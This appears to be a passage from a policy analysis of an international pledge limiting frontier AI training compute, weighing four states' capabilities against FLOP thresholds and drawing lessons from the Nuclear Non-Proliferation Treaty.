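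### Four doubtful cases

Canada, Israel, Russia and Switzerland each have a developer that trains its own large models. The last column uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| State | Developer and model | Parameters in use at a time | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere, Command A (2025) | 111 billion | 15 trillion |
| Israel | AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.5 Large (2024) | 94 billion | 18 trillion |
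| Russia | Sberbank, GigaChat 3 Ultra (2025) | 36 billion | 46 trillion |
| Switzerland | Two federal universities, Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 24 trillion |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If Command A used a similar number, it could be close to the EU's threshold. The other three are probably below that threshold, and all four are very likely above MIRI's.

Canada has the most to lose commercially. Investors valued Cohere at $6.8 billion in August 2025, and the Canadian government has promised it up to C$240 million towards computing. Cohere sells models to businesses that want to run them on a few chips, so it needs huge training runs less than Mistral does. A pledge set at 10^25 FLOP might stop its next large model, and Canada is the closest of the four to having something real to give up at that threshold.

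Israel resembles Britain on a smaller scale. Its best-known link to the frontier is the Tel Aviv office of Safe Superintelligence, an American company that investors valued at $32 billion in 2025. A narrow pledge would not cover that office. The Israel-1 supercomputer belongs to Nvidia and has 2,048 H100s, which would take about 143 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Russia is short of chips because of sanctions. Yandex's largest publicly disclosed supercomputer has 1,592 of Nvidia's older A100s, enough for about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Russia probably has more than that, some of it smuggled, but there is no sign of a frontier programme. Russia's signature would matter mainly because, if it stayed outside the regime, the country would be a plausible place for banned work and few governments could pressure it.

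Switzerland has the best public machine of the four. Alps, in Lugano, has 10,752 GH200 chips, about twice as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. It could perform a 10^25 FLOP training run in 27 days if scientists gave up the whole machine. Training Apertus, the Swiss language model, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, Switzerland would give up the option of training a somewhat larger successor.

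At 10^24 FLOP, then, a narrow pledge would take real work from all four. None of them would slow the frontier at any line.

Nearly all the remaining states would give up nothing today by making a pledge at 10^25 FLOP or above. Most have neither a public supercomputer that could exceed that threshold nor a developer with plans to use one that way. A few, such as Italy, have the supercomputer but no such developer.

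### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed

Most members of the nuclear treaty had no bomb programme to give up, so it is the obvious place to look for what pledges achieve when states give up nothing. Philipp Bleek, a political scientist, counted 31 states known to have at least explored building nuclear weapons. Seventeen of them started a weapons programme and ten obtained a weapon.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. It has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, and five of them are recognised nuclear powers. That leaves about 23 states on Bleek's list among the other 186 parties, so roughly seven in eight of the states that renounced nuclear weapons had never seriously looked into them.

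Sweden had a nuclear weapons programme to give up. It began research in 1945 and later considered an arsenal of about 100 small weapons for use against an invasion. Its parliament put off the decision on whether to build them in 1958, and during the 1960s the armed forces came to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons. By the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, its leaders had largely decided against the bomb.

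Switzerland took longer to give up the idea of nuclear weapons. Its government declared in 1958 that the army should have them if necessary, and in 1962 voters rejected a proposal to ban them. Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1977. The treaty made an open weapons programme much harder to justify, but the country kept a committee on the nuclear option until 1988.

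South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. South Korea and Taiwan both signed the treaty in 1968 but worked secretly towards a weapon in the 1970s, until American pressure, including threats to withdraw support, stopped them.

Scholars disagree about how much the treaty itself did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Jacques Hymans argues that very few national leaders have wanted the bomb badly enough to build it. If he is right, most members promised not to build something they would not have built anyway. Nicholas Miller gives much of the credit to the threat of American sanctions, which deterred states that depended on the United States. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the regime as a bargain in which the superpowers cooperated to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons.

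Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu provide the most direct evidence that the treaty mattered. In a 2016 statistical study, they found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after they tried to correct for the fact that states with little interest in such weapons are the most likely to join. The correction can't be complete, because nobody can observe what a government secretly wants, but the finding is hard to dismiss.

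The treaty probably restrained some states, but for many more it recorded a choice they had already made. It also gave the United States and the Soviet Union a rule to enforce and inspectors to report violations, and some of the restraint that Fuhrmann and Lupu found may come from that enforcement. A renunciation pledge without inspectors or a willing enforcer should have less effect.

### What a free pledge is worth

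The best practical reason to collect pledges from states with nothing to give up is that this leaves fewer places for frontier work to move to. MIRI worries that companies and researchers will relocate to states outside the regime, and that member states will secretly send research there. Companies do relocate. In 2025 the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

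Only a pledge that covers foreign companies as well as domestic ones would stop a developer from moving to a state to train frontier AI there. Most states lack the chips and power such a developer would need, and Oxford's researchers found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 32 countries. Still, a government can promise to refuse frontier training much more easily before a company arrives than after. MIRI notes that companies outside the coalition would lobby their governments not to join, and a state like Quillon has no such company yet.

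States that give up nothing by signing a pledge today may also give up real capacity later. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run will cost about $8 million in six years, slightly less than the hardware for a 10^24 FLOP run costs now. Dozens more governments and universities could then afford it. This holds only if the pledge sets a fixed compute threshold, because one that rises with the frontier would stay out of reach for nearly all of these states.

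A government that gives up nothing by signing has not shown that it will keep the promise once doing so requires a sacrifice. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway, so a good record of compliance is weak evidence of how members will behave under a demanding rule. The later value of such a pledge therefore depends on inspection and on penalties that somebody is prepared to impose.

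The argument from legitimacy is harder to weigh. A regime in which the United States and China inspect other countries' data centres, and may eventually seize their hardware, would look much less like a cartel if 150 states had accepted the same limit. However, consent would be most persuasive from states with reason to refuse. India has rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades as discriminatory, and its signature on an AI pledge would be stronger evidence of the regime's fairness than fifty from states like Quillon.

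Support from many states has not been enough to make nuclear-armed states disarm. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it.

Members could also offer states benefits for signing, such as the supervised computing that MIRI would offer poorer states. A similar offer may have backfired in the nuclear case. Fuhrmann found in an earlier study that states which received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. If Quillon were given 3,000 chips of its own for renouncing frontier AI, it could cross the EU's compute threshold in about 97 days. Access to chips in another member's data centre would give Quillon most of the benefit and would be much easier to withdraw.

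The number of members is also a very poor measure of what a regime covers. If every United Nations member except the United States and China made a broad pledge, the regime would include 191 of 193 states but leave out about 82 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022.

Pledges from states with nothing to give up can still be accepted if they are broad, set a fixed limit and require little from other parties. Inspectors could borrow a method from the nuclear regime, where about a hundred states with hardly any nuclear material have signed a shortened inspection agreement. The original version let a state build a nuclear facility without telling inspectors until about six months before nuclear material arrived, and the International Atomic Energy Agency tightened it in 2005. An AI version could excuse Quillon from routine visits as long as it declared its few chips each year and reported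 any large data centre before construction began.
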